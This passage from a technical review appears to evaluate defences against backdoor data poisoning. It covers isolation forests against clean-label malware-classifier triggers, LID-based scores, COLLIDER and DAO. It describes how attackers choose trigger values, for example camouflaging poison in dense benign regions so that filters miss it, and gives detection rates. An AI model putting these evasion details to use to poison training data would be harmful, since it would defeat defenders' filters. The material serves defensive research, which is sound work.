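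### Malware classifiers and 6,000 poisoned files

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) tested an isolation forest on a clean-label attack. Security companies often train malware classifiers on publicly submitted files labeled by several antivirus engines. An attacker can add a trigger to harmless programs and submit them, and the engines will correctly label them benign. If the classifier learns to associate the trigger with benign files, malware that carries the trigger can get past it.

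The main experiments used EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, half of them benign. It describes each program by 2,351 numbers, such as its size and the number of web addresses it contains. The trigger consisted of fixed values for 17 features that the attackers' tool could change without breaking the program. Severi and colleagues poisoned 6,000 benign files, or 1% of the training set and 2% of the benign class.

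Two of the three methods for choosing the trigger's values set each feature independently. One used the rarest value of each feature, and the other used common values that gave the classifier little evidence for either class. Once three or four features were set, no clean file had the same combination of values.

The third method placed the poison in a dense region of benign files. It chose the feature that pointed most strongly towards "benign", then a common value of that feature that also pointed towards "benign". It discarded every file without that value and repeated the process on the remaining files. The trigger was therefore a combination of values that real benign programs already had. Even when the trigger had 32 features, hundreds or thousands of clean files could share all of its values.

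The defenders assumed that an attacker would use features that mattered to the classifier, so they kept only the 32 most important input features and did not use deep features. They compared the isolation forest, at its default settings, with two other filters. The first used HDBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense groups, to remove files according to how well each fitted its cluster. The second adapted spectral signatures to the 32 features and removed the 15% of benign-labelled files with the highest scores.

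The table shows the results for LightGBM, a classifier made of decision trees. The attack success rate counts only malware that a clean model recognises.

| Trigger values | Filter | Poisoned files removed | Benign files removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | None | 0 | 0 | 41% |
| Rare | HDBSCAN | 3,825 | 102,251 | 26% |
| Rare | Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 29% |
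| Rare | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 0.8% |
| Common, weak evidence | None | 0 | 0 | 44% |
| Common, weak evidence | HDBSCAN | 3,372 | 93,430 | 29% |
| Common, weak evidence | Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 33% |
| Common, weak evidence | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 0.8% |
| Dense benign region | None | 0 | 0 | 17% |
| Dense benign region | HDBSCAN | 1,607 | 115,282 | 16% |
| Dense benign region | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 21% |
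| Dense benign region | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 16% |

Against the first two triggers, the forest removed every poisoned file and less than 4% of the benign ones. The true share of benign files removed may be even lower, because the benign column probably includes the poisoned files. Spectral signatures removed 15% of all benign-labelled files, which is 45,000, and the column shows almost exactly this number regardless of how many of the removed files were poisoned. If the column does include poisoned files, the forest removed only 5,184 clean files in the first test.

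The other two filters did much worse. Removing 15% of the benign-labelled files at random would catch about 900 of the 6,000 poisoned ones, so spectral signatures did little better than chance against the first two triggers and worse than chance against the third. HDBSCAN caught more than half of the poisoned files for the first two triggers, but it also removed about a third of the benign data.

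The forest failed against the dense-region trigger, removing 3.4% of the poisoned files and 3.0% of the benign ones, about what random removal would achieve. A few cuts can't separate poisoned files from the clean files around them if both have the same values for the trigger's features. This camouflage also lowered the attack's success rate, to 17% instead of 41% or 44%, because the many clean files offset the poison's influence on the classifier.

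The forest gave similar results when the classifier was a four-layer neural network. It removed all 6,000 poisoned files for each of the first two triggers but only 175 for the third. Spectral signatures removed 904 of the files with the third trigger, about as many as random removal would, yet the attack success rate fell from 15% to 3%. Without a random-removal control, such a drop is weak evidence that the filter detected the poisoned files.

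The forest's success also depended on the choice of features. With all 2,351 original features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files. Severi and colleagues concluded that the poisoned and clean files were not separable enough in those features. The forest's random choice of features for its cuts probably contributed. If every feature is equally likely, a cut uses one of the 17 trigger features less than 1% of the time, and a path of eight cuts includes one only about 6% of the time. On two other malware datasets, also with the original features, the forest found 12.5% of the poisoned PDF files and none of the poisoned Android apps.

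Deep features might make this kind of selection unnecessary, because training can strengthen the features that respond to a trigger. But deep features might also spread the trigger's signal over many coordinates, and these experiments can't show which effect matters more. Huang and colleagues' test of isolation forests on CLIP provides more direct evidence.

### What later malware research found

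Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, repeated the comparison on the 2018 and 2024 versions of EMBER. They again poisoned 1% of the training data and gave the forest the 32 most important features, but tried eight ways of choosing the trigger's values. The forest caught 99.7% to 100% of the poison for the two triggers it had caught before, and 0% to 2.6% for the dense-region trigger.

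They also found that camouflage need not make the attack much less successful. In their strongest tests, the attacker poisoned benign files that resembled malware instead of choosing benign files at random. Before any filtering, the dense-region trigger had a success rate of 87% on the 2018 data and 72% on the 2024 data, and another trigger, made of values that often occur together and give the classifier little evidence, reached 99% on the 2024 data. The forest caught only 10% of the second trigger's poison. Utomo and colleagues edited the feature values directly instead of building working programs, so a real attacker might do less well.

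HDBSCAN and spectral signatures were also weaker against the better-hidden triggers. Spectral signatures caught 59% to 98% of the poisoned samples for the two conspicuous triggers, but only 1% to 10% for two of the stealthier triggers that remained effective. Because all three filters were weaker against the same kind of trigger, combining them may not add much protection.

A more promising defence against the dense-region attack uses labels as well as geometry. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) group the benign-labelled files into dense clusters using the 16 most important features. They assume that the largest cluster is clean and train a classifier on it together with the malware. They then add the clusters that are easiest for this classifier to label correctly, retrain, and repeat. Poisoned clusters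 should be among the last to join, because they are hard to label correctly for a classifier that has not learned the trigger.

With 4% of the training data poisoned, discarding the suspicious clusters cut the success rate of the dense-region attack from 49% to 1.5%. For the two more conspicuous triggers, the average success rate fell from 99% to 7%. The method needs no trusted clean data, but it needs class labels, which web-scale image-caption datasets lack. The defended classifiers also wrongly flagged 2.0% to 2.4% of benign files as malware, which matters to security companies because each false alarm disrupts a customer. The method's designers point out that an attacker could include some unimportant features in the trigger, so that the poisoned files no longer cluster in the 16 features the defender examines. This would probably also weaken the attack.

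*PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2020 results as evidence that anomaly detection cannot fully protect malware classifiers, and repairs the trained network instead of filtering the training data. Its method fine-tunes the network on clean data amounting to 1% of the training set, and reduced attack success from 100% to almost zero. But in *RAMP* (2026), three defences that don't use outlier scores gave limited protection against a clean-label attack on classifiers that read a program's raw bytes.

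## Local intrinsic dimensionality as a score

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a sample. Like LOF, it is computed from neighbour distances, but it does not use the spacing around those neighbours. The case for using it to detect poisoned samples comes largely from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly at test time to fool a trained model.

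### From the volume of a ball to a dimension

Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. In m dimensions, volume is proportional to the m-th power of the radius. Someone who knew only the radii and volumes of two balls could therefore work out the dimension of the space:

V₂/V₁ = (r₂/r₁)^m, so m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

In a dataset, the number of samples inside a ball can stand in for its volume. If 10 samples lie within distance 1 of a given sample and 80 lie within distance 2, doubling the radius multiplies the count by eight, so the estimated local dimension is ln 8 / ln 2 = 3. The data near that sample spread out as if they filled a three-dimensional space, even if every vector has 512 coordinates.

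Houle (2015), in *Inlierness, Outlierness, Hubness and Discriminability*, turned this idea into an exact definition by replacing counts with probabilities. Let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn sample lies within distance r of the sample x. Comparing the radius r with a slightly larger radius (1 + ε)r, and letting ε shrink to zero, gives

ID(r) = lim ln(F((1 + ε)r) / F(r)) / ln(1 + ε) = r F′(r) / F(r)

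where F′ is the derivative of F. The LID of x is the value that ID(r) approaches as r tends to zero.

If the data around x spread evenly over an m-dimensional surface, F(r) is c·r^m for some constant c. Its derivative is c·m·r^(m−1), so r F′(r)/F(r) is exactly m. The constant c cancels, so a hundred times as many samples in the same region would leave the LID unchanged. Real data are less regular, so their LID is usually not a whole number.

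The same formula measures how poorly distance separates near samples from far ones. Increasing a ball's radius by 1% adds about 2% more samples at an LID of 2 and about 22% more at an LID of 20. A high LID is therefore a local form of distance concentration, which makes nearest neighbours less meaningful in high dimensions.

### Estimating LID from neighbour distances

A defender doesn't know F and can't shrink r to zero, because a finite dataset has no neighbours at very small distances. *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues, 2015) derived several estimators that need only a list of neighbour distances. Later work on tampered data mostly uses one of these, the maximum-likelihood estimator. It assumes that F follows a power law close to the sample, so that F(r)/F(w) = (r/w)^m for every distance r up to some limit w.

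Under this assumption, a neighbour at distance rᵢ adds ln m + (m − 1) ln(rᵢ/w) to the log-likelihood, apart from terms that don't involve m. Setting the derivative of the total to zero and using the k-distance r_k as the limit w gives

LID(x) = −1 / (mean of ln(rᵢ/r_k) over the k nearest neighbours)

In the earlier example with clean samples at 0 to 4 and one poisoned sample at 10, the poisoned sample's four nearest neighbours are at distances of 6, 7, 8 and 9. The four logarithms are

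- ln(6/9) = −0.405
- ln(7/9) = −0.251
- ln(8/9) = −0.118
- ln(9/9) = 0

Their mean is −0.194, so the estimated LID is 1/0.194, or about 5.2. The clean sample at 0 has neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives an LID of 1.7. The highest clean score is 2.9, for the sample at 2, so the poisoned sample ranks first.

All six samples lie on a line, which has one dimension, so these estimates are all too high. Even when the power law holds exactly, the estimator averages k/(k − 2) times the true value. The average is double the true value for k = 4 and 11% too high for k = 20. This bias inflates all scores by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

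Amsaleg and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the LID estimate is about LID/√k, where k is the number of neighbours. By their formula, an estimate of 10 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 18 with 20 neighbours, and of 8.4 to 12.4 with 100. Using more neighbours reduces this random error, but the added neighbours lie farther from the sample, where the power law may no longer hold.

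Scoring samples one at a time takes less computation with LID than with a density ratio. LID needs only one neighbour search per sample because it doesn't require the neighbours' own k-distances.

### What a high LID can mean

The poisoned sample at 10 scores 5.2, even though the region around it has nowhere near five dimensions, because the gap between it and its neighbours makes the nearest almost as far away as the fourth nearest.

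Houle describes what happens as a ball grows around a sample that lies outside a crowd. At first the ball takes in only a few scattered samples, but when it reaches the crowd the count climbs steeply, so ID(r) rises with r. The theory treats such a rise as the mark of an outlier and a fall as the mark of an inlier. No estimator of how ID(r) changes with distance existed when Houle wrote, but the ordinary LID estimate reflects part of the rise because it uses all distances up to the k-distance.

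Anderberg and colleagues cite empirical evidence that outliers tend to have high LID. But a clean sample can also have a high LID if the data around it vary in many directions. Amsaleg and colleagues found that LID differs considerably from region to region within real datasets. A filter that removes the samples with the highest LID may therefore first remove clean samples from the regions where the data vary in the most directions.

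One remedy is to compare a sample with its neighbors, as LOF does. In *Intrinsic Dimensional Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, von Brünken, Houle and Zimek (2015) proposed IDOS, a score that uses intrinsic dimension where LOF uses density. They report substantially better precision than LOF-type scores, especially on large datasets with many dimensions.

LID handles uneven density well. The earlier example has a tight clean group near 0, a loose clean group from 20 to 40 and a poisoned sample at 1.4. With k = 4, the poisoned sample has an LID of 7.9. No sample in either clean group scores above 2.9, because the spacing within a group has no effect on LID.

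If the poisoned sample is instead at 52, beyond the loose group, its LID is 2.7, lower than that of two of the ten clean samples, whereas SLOF with k = 2 ranked it first. LID does worse because the gap of 12 is small compared with the width of the group, so the neighbour distances grow quickly, from 12 to 27. The LID of an isolated sample depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of the neighbours behind it.

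### The argument from adversarial examples

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, explained why tampering might raise LID. They assumed that natural images, which occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, lie on or near surfaces of low dimension. The LID of a clean image is then the dimension of its surface. An attacker who can change every pixel isn't confined to that surface, so the altered image very probably ends up slightly off it, in a region with far more dimensions.

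The estimator uses only the sample's neighbours, so it can't measure that region directly. Ma and colleagues expect those neighbours to come from several surfaces. If nearly all of them came from the image's original surface, the network would probably still classify the image correctly. Neighbours from several surfaces together span more dimensions than any one surface, which should raise the estimate.

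Even a single surface produces the effect. Suppose that clean data spread evenly over a flat m-dimensional surface and that tampering lifts a sample to a height h above it. A clean sample at distance r from the lifted one is √(r² − h²) away from the point directly beneath it, so F(r) is proportional to (r² − h²)^(m/2). For distances greater than h, this gives

ID(r) = m · r² / (r² − h²)

A sample on the surface has h = 0 and an ID of m. The ID at the k-distance is 1.33m when h is half that distance and 5.3m when h is 90% of it. Tampering therefore has little effect on LID unless it moves the sample by a distance comparable to the spacing of the clean data. Using a small random batch as the reference set widens this spacing and makes small displacements harder to detect.

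Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021) derived more general bounds on the LID of a displaced sample in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*. They found that the lower bound in particular rises with the size of the displacement. This supports using LID to detect large changes but gives weaker support for using it to detect small ones.

Ma and colleagues also constructed an example in which density fails to distinguish an adversarial point from a normal one. Each point has 50 neighbours at an average distance of 0.19, and a standard density estimate gives both the same value. But the adversarial point has an LID of about 4.36, while the normal point has an LID of about 1.53.

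Their main experiments used the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers). They estimated the LID of each test image at every layer of a trained network, using 20 or 30 neighbours from a batch of 100 normal images. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise adversarial images from these values. Against the strongest of five attacks, its AUC was 99.2% on MNIST, 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN. A detector that combined density with the network's uncertainty reached 95.4%, 93.8% and 90.7%. LID also did better than this detector against the other four attacks on all three datasets, although its AUC on CIFAR-10 was only about 82% for two of them.

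The experiments included images with random noise of the same magnitude as the adversarial changes. On CIFAR-10, at the network's final layer, these noisy images had nearly the same LID as unmodified ones, while adversarial images scored much higher. Random noise should also push an image off the surface of natural images, so displacement in pixel space can't fully explain the difference. The network probably filters out random noise to a large extent but responds strongly to changes designed to mislead it. Consistent with this, LID began to distinguish adversarial images only in the later, fully connected layers. A backdoor trigger should resemble an adversarial change in this respect, provided the network has learned to respond to it.

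An attacker can also try to keep LID low while fooling the network. Ma and colleagues tested such an attack against a detector that used a single layer, and the attack failed on at least 95.7% of images in each dataset. This is weak evidence that the detector is robust, because the attack's search can get stuck even when an undetectable adversarial image exists.

These results don't transfer directly to a poisoned training set. The detector was trained on labelled adversarial examples, but a defender facing an unknown backdoor has no labelled poison to train on. The CIFAR-10 detector, trained on one attack, did reach an AUC of 82% to 93% on four attacks that were not in its training data. But all the neighbours were normal images, and a defender may have no clean reference set. In a poisoned training set, a sample's neighbours can also be poisoned.

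The same estimator is still used to find unusual inputs. *SupLID* (2025), for example, uses it to help networks that label every part of an image detect unfamiliar objects.

### COLLIDER: filtering the data during training

*COLLIDER* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2022) applied the high-LID argument to backdoors. They reasoned that a successful attack has to move poisoned samples away from all clean data, and that the region containing them would need a higher dimension. The second claim is a conjecture, and poisoned samples that gather closely enough to become one another's neighbours can instead have unusually low LID.

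They also cite a proof that samples with high LID need smaller changes to become adversarial, but the proof doesn't show that an attack raises a sample's LID.

COLLIDER is a method for training a network on suspect data without first training a separate network to find the poison. At the start of each epoch, or pass through the training data, it selects a subset of every class and trains only on those subsets. The selection starts from each sample's gradient, which describes how the sample would change the network's weights. The gradients of clean samples tend to lie close together, while those of poisoned samples are larger and more scattered. COLLIDER therefore selects subsets whose gradients represent the whole class well, which favours samples with gradients near the centre of the class.

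This difference fades after the first few epochs, so Dolatabadi and colleagues added LID to the objective. For a class with samples V, COLLIDER looks for the subset S, up to a fixed size, that minimises

Σ over i in V of min over j in S of [ dᵢⱼ + λ · LID(xⱼ) ]

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the gradients of samples i and j. Each sample i in the class contributes the lowest penalty given by any representative j in the subset, and the penalty is higher if j has a high LID. The weight λ was 0.01 in all the experiments. Finding the best subset would take too long, so a greedy algorithm approximates it.

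The LID estimates differ from the basic version in three ways:

- The neighbours come from the same class as the scored sample. Clean images of one class should have similar features, which makes a poisoned image easier to distinguish.
- The features are the network's raw output scores, one for each class. The program has already computed these for the gradients, so LID adds little to the cost.
- Each sample's score is a moving average over several epochs, because a single estimate is noisy.

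LID is meaningless until the network has learned useful features. COLLIDER therefore uses gradients alone until accuracy on held-out data has settled. The LID term started at epoch 30 of 120 for BadNets, a dirty-label attack that adds a small patch to images and changes their labels, and at epoch 50 for two other attacks.

In every epoch from then on, COLLIDER also permanently discards the samples with the highest average LID. In the BadNets experiment, the training subset was 30% of each class, so COLLIDER gradually discarded the other 70%, or about 34,000 images. The dataset contained around 500 poisoned images.

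### Results and the contribution of LID

The table shows averages over five runs. "Gradients only" is the same selection method without LID. The label-consistent attack is the clean-label attack from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, with a fainter trigger in all four corners.

| Attack and dataset | Share of target class poisoned | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, gradients only | Attack success, COLLIDER | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, COLLIDER |
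|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.98% | 74.9% | 4.8% | 92.2% | 80.7% |
| Label-consistent, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 100% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 92.5% | 82.1% |
| Faint stripes, SVHN | 10% | 77.4% | 24.3% | 6.2% | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| Slight warping, CIFAR-10 | 40% | 92.2% | 5.7% | 4.3% | 91.6% | 84.3% |
| Hidden-trigger patches, 12 ImageNet classes | 40% | 49.4% | 37.6% | 19.1% | 91.4% | 85.2% |

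The paper's "injection rate" of 10% is a share of the target class. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so the poisoning rate in the first two rows is 1% of the whole training set. This is still 100 times the 0.01% that can be enough to backdoor CLIP.

Adding LID made the greatest difference against BadNets, but the attack's success with gradients alone varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 34.6 percentage points. With LID added, the standard deviation fell to 1.5 points. Against the label-consistent and warping attacks, gradients alone already provided most of the protection.

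Dolatabadi and colleagues found that adding LID to gradients made the BadNets attack fail, although it kept only slightly more poisoned samples out of the training subset. With gradients alone, the share of poisoned samples left out dropped suddenly after the first few epochs, and the extra ones that got through were enough to plant the backdoor.

Because COLLIDER combines gradients and LID, these comparisons measure what LID adds to gradient selection, not how well it works alone. They also don't separate the effect of the LID term in the objective from that of permanently removing high-LID samples. Plots of LID for clean and poisoned samples under the first three attacks give more direct evidence. Poisoned samples generally scored higher, and the highest scores all belonged to poisoned samples. The difference was smaller for the label-consistent attack, which used a fainter trigger. In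 these cases, a defender could therefore remove the samples with the very highest scores and lose little clean data, but would have to discard clean samples to catch the remaining poisoned ones.

A related experiment suggests that training on fewer labels doesn't by itself prevent the backdoor. Dolatabadi and colleagues removed the labels from a different random part of the data in each epoch and trained on all the images with a method that can use unlabelled ones. The BadNets success rate was still 99.6%. This isn't an exact control for COLLIDER, because the unlabelled part kept changing and the experiment kept every image in the dataset.

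The number of neighbours also affected the results, as expected given the estimator's random error. With 20 neighbours and a 30% subset, the BadNets success rate was 14.6%, about three times the 4.8% in the main experiment. Using more neighbours made the network more robust but reduced its clean accuracy.

COLLIDER's main drawback is that it reduces clean accuracy. Against BadNets, gradient selection alone cut accuracy from 92.2% to 84.9%, and adding LID lowered it to 80.7%. In the same test, spectral signatures reduced the attack success rate to 1.2% and kept accuracy at 92.1%. It did equally well against the label-consistent attack but had no effect on the faint stripes, where COLLIDER succeeded. Spectral signatures also requires training the network twice, and took 85 minutes on BadNets, compared with 63 for COLLIDER.

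Dolatabadi and colleagues tried to recover accuracy by adding back the images outside the subset without their labels. On BadNets, this raised accuracy to 84.7% and left the attack success rate at 4.1%. On the faint stripes, it raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 31.2%. Removing an image's label leaves any trigger in the image, and in a clean-label attack the label was already correct.

COLLIDER computes its scores without trusted clean samples, unlike an earlier LID detector that took its features from a network trained on clean data. But it needs class labels to choose neighbours and to select a subset of each class. A defender with only images and captions would have to look for neighbours across the whole mixed dataset, where clean samples vary much more than within one class.

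## Density ratios corrected for local dimension

Because SLOF leaves out the exponent, it gives the ratio of densities only if the data are one-dimensional everywhere. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) corrects this by using LID as the exponent.

Suppose a sample's k-distance is 1.2 times its neighbour's. The balls with these radii each contain k samples, so the neighbour's density is higher by the ratio of the balls' volumes. That ratio is 1.2 in one dimension, 1.44 in two, and 1.2^20, or about 38, in twenty. SLOF uses 1.2 in all three cases.

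Leaving out the exponent matters when a dataset mixes regions of different dimension. It would matter little if the dimension were the same everywhere, because raising every ratio to the same power doesn't change their order. Where density is constant, the volume needed to hold 16 neighbours varies by about 25% by chance. The k-distance therefore varies by about 12.5% in a two-dimensional region but by only 1.25% in a twenty-dimensional one, so a ratio of 1.2 is unremarkable in two dimensions but extraordinary in twenty. If a clean sample in the two-dimensional region has a ratio of 1.25 and a poisoned sample in the twenty-dimensional region has a ratio of 1.2, SLOF ranks the clean sample as more anomalous. With the exponents included, the clean sample scores 1.6 and the poisoned one 38.

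### From a density ratio to a formula

Anderberg and colleagues derived DAO from a ratio of densities in an idealised, infinitely large dataset. Let F_p(ε) be the probability that a randomly drawn sample lies within distance ε of the sample p. The density at p is F_p(ε) divided by the volume of a ball of radius ε. A ball of the same radius around a neighbour o has the same volume, so the volumes cancel, and the ratio of the neighbour's density to the sample's own is F_o(ε)/F_p(ε). Averaging over random neighbours within ε of p, and letting ε shrink to zero, gives the asymptotic local density ratio:

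ALDR(p) = lim of the mean of F_o(ε) / F_p(ε) over random samples o within ε of p

Three further steps turn this limit into a score that a defender can compute from a finite dataset.

1. Separate the two uses of ε. One radius determines which neighbours to average over, and another determines where to measure density. The second shrinks to zero first, so that each neighbour can be treated on its own.
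2. Choose the radius for measuring density so that the ball around p contains a fixed share s of all data. Call this radius r_p, and let r_o be the radius that contains the same share around o. Then F_p(r_p) and F_o(r_o) both equal s, so the density ratio F_o(r_p)/F_p(r_p) equals F_o(r_p)/F_o(r_o). Both probabilities now describe the surroundings of o.
3. Apply the power law behind LID. As s shrinks, F_o(r_p)/F_o(r_o) approaches (r_p/r_o)^LID(o).

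In a dataset of n samples, setting s to k/n makes the k-distances natural estimates of r_p and r_o. The average over random neighbours becomes an average over the k nearest:

DAO(p) = mean of [k-distance(p) / k-distance(o)]^LID(o) over the neighbours o of p

Each term in this score estimates the ratio of the amount of data within the sample's k-distance of the neighbour to the amount within the same distance of the sample. Setting every LID to 1 turns the score into SLOF.

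The exponent in DAO is the neighbour's LID. The sample's own LID, which can be high simply because a gap surrounds the sample, doesn't appear in its score. DAO compares densities and uses dimension only to convert distances into densities, unlike IDOS, the earlier score by von Brünken and colleagues.

In the earlier example, with clean samples at 0 to 4 and one poisoned sample at 10, the poisoned sample has a SLOF of 3.2 and a DAO score of 23 for k = 4. The highest clean scores are 1.4 for SLOF and 2.9 for DAO. Both methods rank the poisoned sample first, but DAO does so by a much wider margin.

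DAO takes little more computation than SLOF if the program estimates LID from the neighbour distances it has already found. Huang and colleagues tried it, among other scores, on poisoned CLIP data. DAO's derivation holds only in the limit as neighbourhoods shrink to zero size, but the 16th-nearest neighbour in a random batch of 1,024 images may be far away. The derivation doesn't establish how good the approximation is at that distance.

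### Ratios below 1

Under the theory behind DAO, any ratio other than 1 is anomalous, but Anderberg and colleagues set aside ratios below 1, which indicate an unusual concentration of data. This matters for backdoors because poisoned samples can form such a concentration. Correcting for dimension doesn't prevent masking, because a positive exponent can't raise a ratio from below 1 to above 1, and an exponent greater than 1 makes it smaller. For example, when three poisoned samples lie at 10, 10.1 and 10.2 and k is 2, the middle one has a SLOF of 0.5 and a DAO score of 0.14, so it looks even less like a sparse outlier after the correction.

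To find both kinds of anomaly, a defender could rank samples by how far the logarithm of their score is from zero. Scores of 38 and 1/38 would then count as equally suspicious. Anderberg and colleagues did not test this method, and it would also flag harmless concentrations.

A dense group of poisoned samples can also raise the scores of clean samples beside it. Suppose a clean sample has 16 neighbours, and 15 of them have the same k-distance as the sample. The last neighbour belongs to a poisoned group and has half that k-distance and an LID of 10. This neighbour's term in the average is 2^10, or 1,024, so the clean sample gets a DAO score of 65 but a SLOF of only 1.06. A filter based on DAO could therefore remove clean samples around the group and leave the poisoned samples in the data.

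### Results on 873 datasets

Anderberg and colleagues compared DAO with SLOF, LOF and plain k-distance on 480 synthetic and 393 real datasets, none of which contained backdoor poison. For each method, they tried values of k from 5 to 100 and reported the result with the highest AUC.

Each synthetic dataset had two separate clusters of 800 samples in a 32-dimensional space. The first cluster always varied in 8 dimensions, while the second varied in 2 to 32, depending on the dataset. The outliers were the roughly 5% of samples in each cluster that were farthest from its centre, allowing for the cluster's shape.

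The table gives average AUCs from Anderberg and colleagues. The first four columns of figures are for synthetic data and differ in the dimension of the second cluster.

| Score | 2 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 16 dimensions | 32 dimensions | 393 real datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-distance | 76.2% | 99.9% | 78.0% | 74.8% | 71.0% |
| SLOF | 99.2% | 99.8% | 98.6% | 95.5% | 73.6% |
| LOF | 99.2% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 96.7% | 74.1% |
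| DAO | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 77.3% |

When both clusters had 8 dimensions, there was no difference to correct for, and all four scores were nearly perfect. As the difference in dimension grew, DAO stayed above 99.5% while the others lost accuracy.

The AUC of plain k-distance fell to about 75% because distances are larger in the cluster with more dimensions. This means k-distance can rank almost every sample there above every sample in the other cluster. If it also ranks every outlier above every inlier within each cluster, an outlier scores higher than an inlier unless the outlier is in the low-dimensional cluster and the inlier is in the high-dimensional one. Those pairs make up a quarter of the total, which leaves an AUC of 75%.

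SLOF and LOF avoid most of this problem because they compare each sample with its own neighbours. Even at 32 dimensions, the correction improved on SLOF by only 4.3 percentage points. These outliers also came from the sparse edge of a cluster, where density ratios work well but where an attacker has no reason to put poison.

The real datasets came from six public collections and had between 2 and 649 features. DAO's average AUC was 3.7 points higher than SLOF's, 3.2 higher than LOF's and 6.3 higher than k-distance's. DAO did worse than SLOF on fewer than 30 of the 393 datasets, and never by more than about 4 points.

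These averages combine very different results. On one thyroid dataset, DAO raised the AUC from 65% with SLOF to 97%. On pendigits, a set of handwritten digits, DAO reached 67%, compared with 56% for SLOF and 96% for k-distance. Masking may explain the pendigits result, because outliers that mask one another can still be far from everything else. A poisoned training set could have the same structure.

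Anderberg and colleagues chose k by AUC, which requires labels, so all the figures are optimistic for a defender, who has none. The choice may also favour DAO, which has a second setting, the number of neighbours used to estimate LID. They tried 12 values of this setting, and if they also chose among those by AUC, DAO had up to 12 times as many chances as SLOF to reach a high score. Many of the datasets were also small. One collection had datasets with as few as 72 samples and roughly 2% outliers, so a single outlier could decide which setting looked best.

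If DAO works for the reason the theory gives, it should help most where LID varies most. Anderberg and colleagues tested this on the real datasets by measuring the average difference between the logarithms of two samples' LIDs. DAO's lead over SLOF grew with this measure. Their fitted line predicts a lead 3.5 points larger when typical samples differ in LID by a factor of two than when they have the same LID. But the correlation was only 0.34, so variation in LID accounts for about 12% of the variance in DAO's lead across datasets. DAO also tended to gain more where neighbouring samples had dissimilar LIDs, though that correlation was weaker.

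Michael Houle, who developed the theory of LID and helped design DAO, told NJIT, his university, that the theory existed long before the team could show its effects in practice. He said the effect "turned out to be elusive". A defender can still measure how much LID varies in a set of deep features without any labels, and so judge whether there is enough variation for the correction to make much difference.

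*Randomized PCA Forest for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Rajabinasab, Pakdaman and colleagues, 2025) describes DAO as an improvement especially for data with many dimensions and varying LID, but still counts k-distance, LOF, SLOF and isolation forest as the state of the art for general use. Arthur Zimek worked on both that paper and DAO, so this assessment is unlikely to reflect hostility towards DAO.

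### When the exponent is wrong

A defender never knows the true LID and has to use an estimate as the exponent, so a small error can greatly change the corrected ratio. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) gives the variance of a maximum-likelihood estimate as about d²/(k − 3), where d is the true dimension and k is the number of neighbours. With 20 neighbours and a true dimension of 20, the standard deviation is 4.9. Raising a k-distance ratio of 1.2 to the true dimension gives 38, but an estimate one standard deviation too low gives 16, and one equally far too high gives 93. With 100 neighbours, the range narrows to between 26 and 56.

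Averaging LID estimates over neighbours doesn't fully remove the error. Overestimates raise the mean more than underestimates lower it, so estimates of 16 and 93 average 54. Nearby samples also share many neighbours, so their estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. The error has the least effect on ordinary samples. Over the same range of estimates for 20 neighbours, a ratio of 1.02 becomes between 1.35 and 1.64 after correction, and a ratio of exactly 1 doesn't change.

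One poor LID estimate can greatly change a DAO score, as in the example with a poisoned sample at 10. All the data lie on a line, so every exponent should be 1 and DAO should equal SLOF, at 3.2. But the clean sample at 2 has an estimated LID of 2.9, and its term alone provides 84% of the DAO score of 23. The error happens to help here because it raises the poisoned sample's score. Ties can cause larger errors. If all k neighbours of a sample are equally far away, its estimated LID is infinite.

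The maximum-likelihood estimator also assumes that the data near a sample are flat and evenly dense, as *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) describes. This assumption is least likely to hold where density changes abruptly, and DAO is meant to find those places.

According to *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026), nearest-neighbour estimates are also systematically too low in high dimensions, where neighbours occupy a large part of the region that contains the data. This error can outweigh the upward bias from using few neighbours. If an LID of 20 is estimated as 15, a ratio of 1.2 is corrected to 1.2^15 ≈ 15 instead of 1.2^20 ≈ 38. That is still a much better correction than SLOF's exponent of 1, but it undervalues outliers in the regions where the correction matters most.

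Péter, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *On the Use of Bagging for Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation*, tried to reduce the random error by estimating LID in many random subsets of the data and averaging the results. This usually lowered the total error, and averaging each sample's estimate with those of nearby samples lowered it further. A defender who already scores images in random batches could similarly repeat the scoring with new batches and average the scores. But averaging can't remove the bias from the wider neighbourhoods in smaller subsets.

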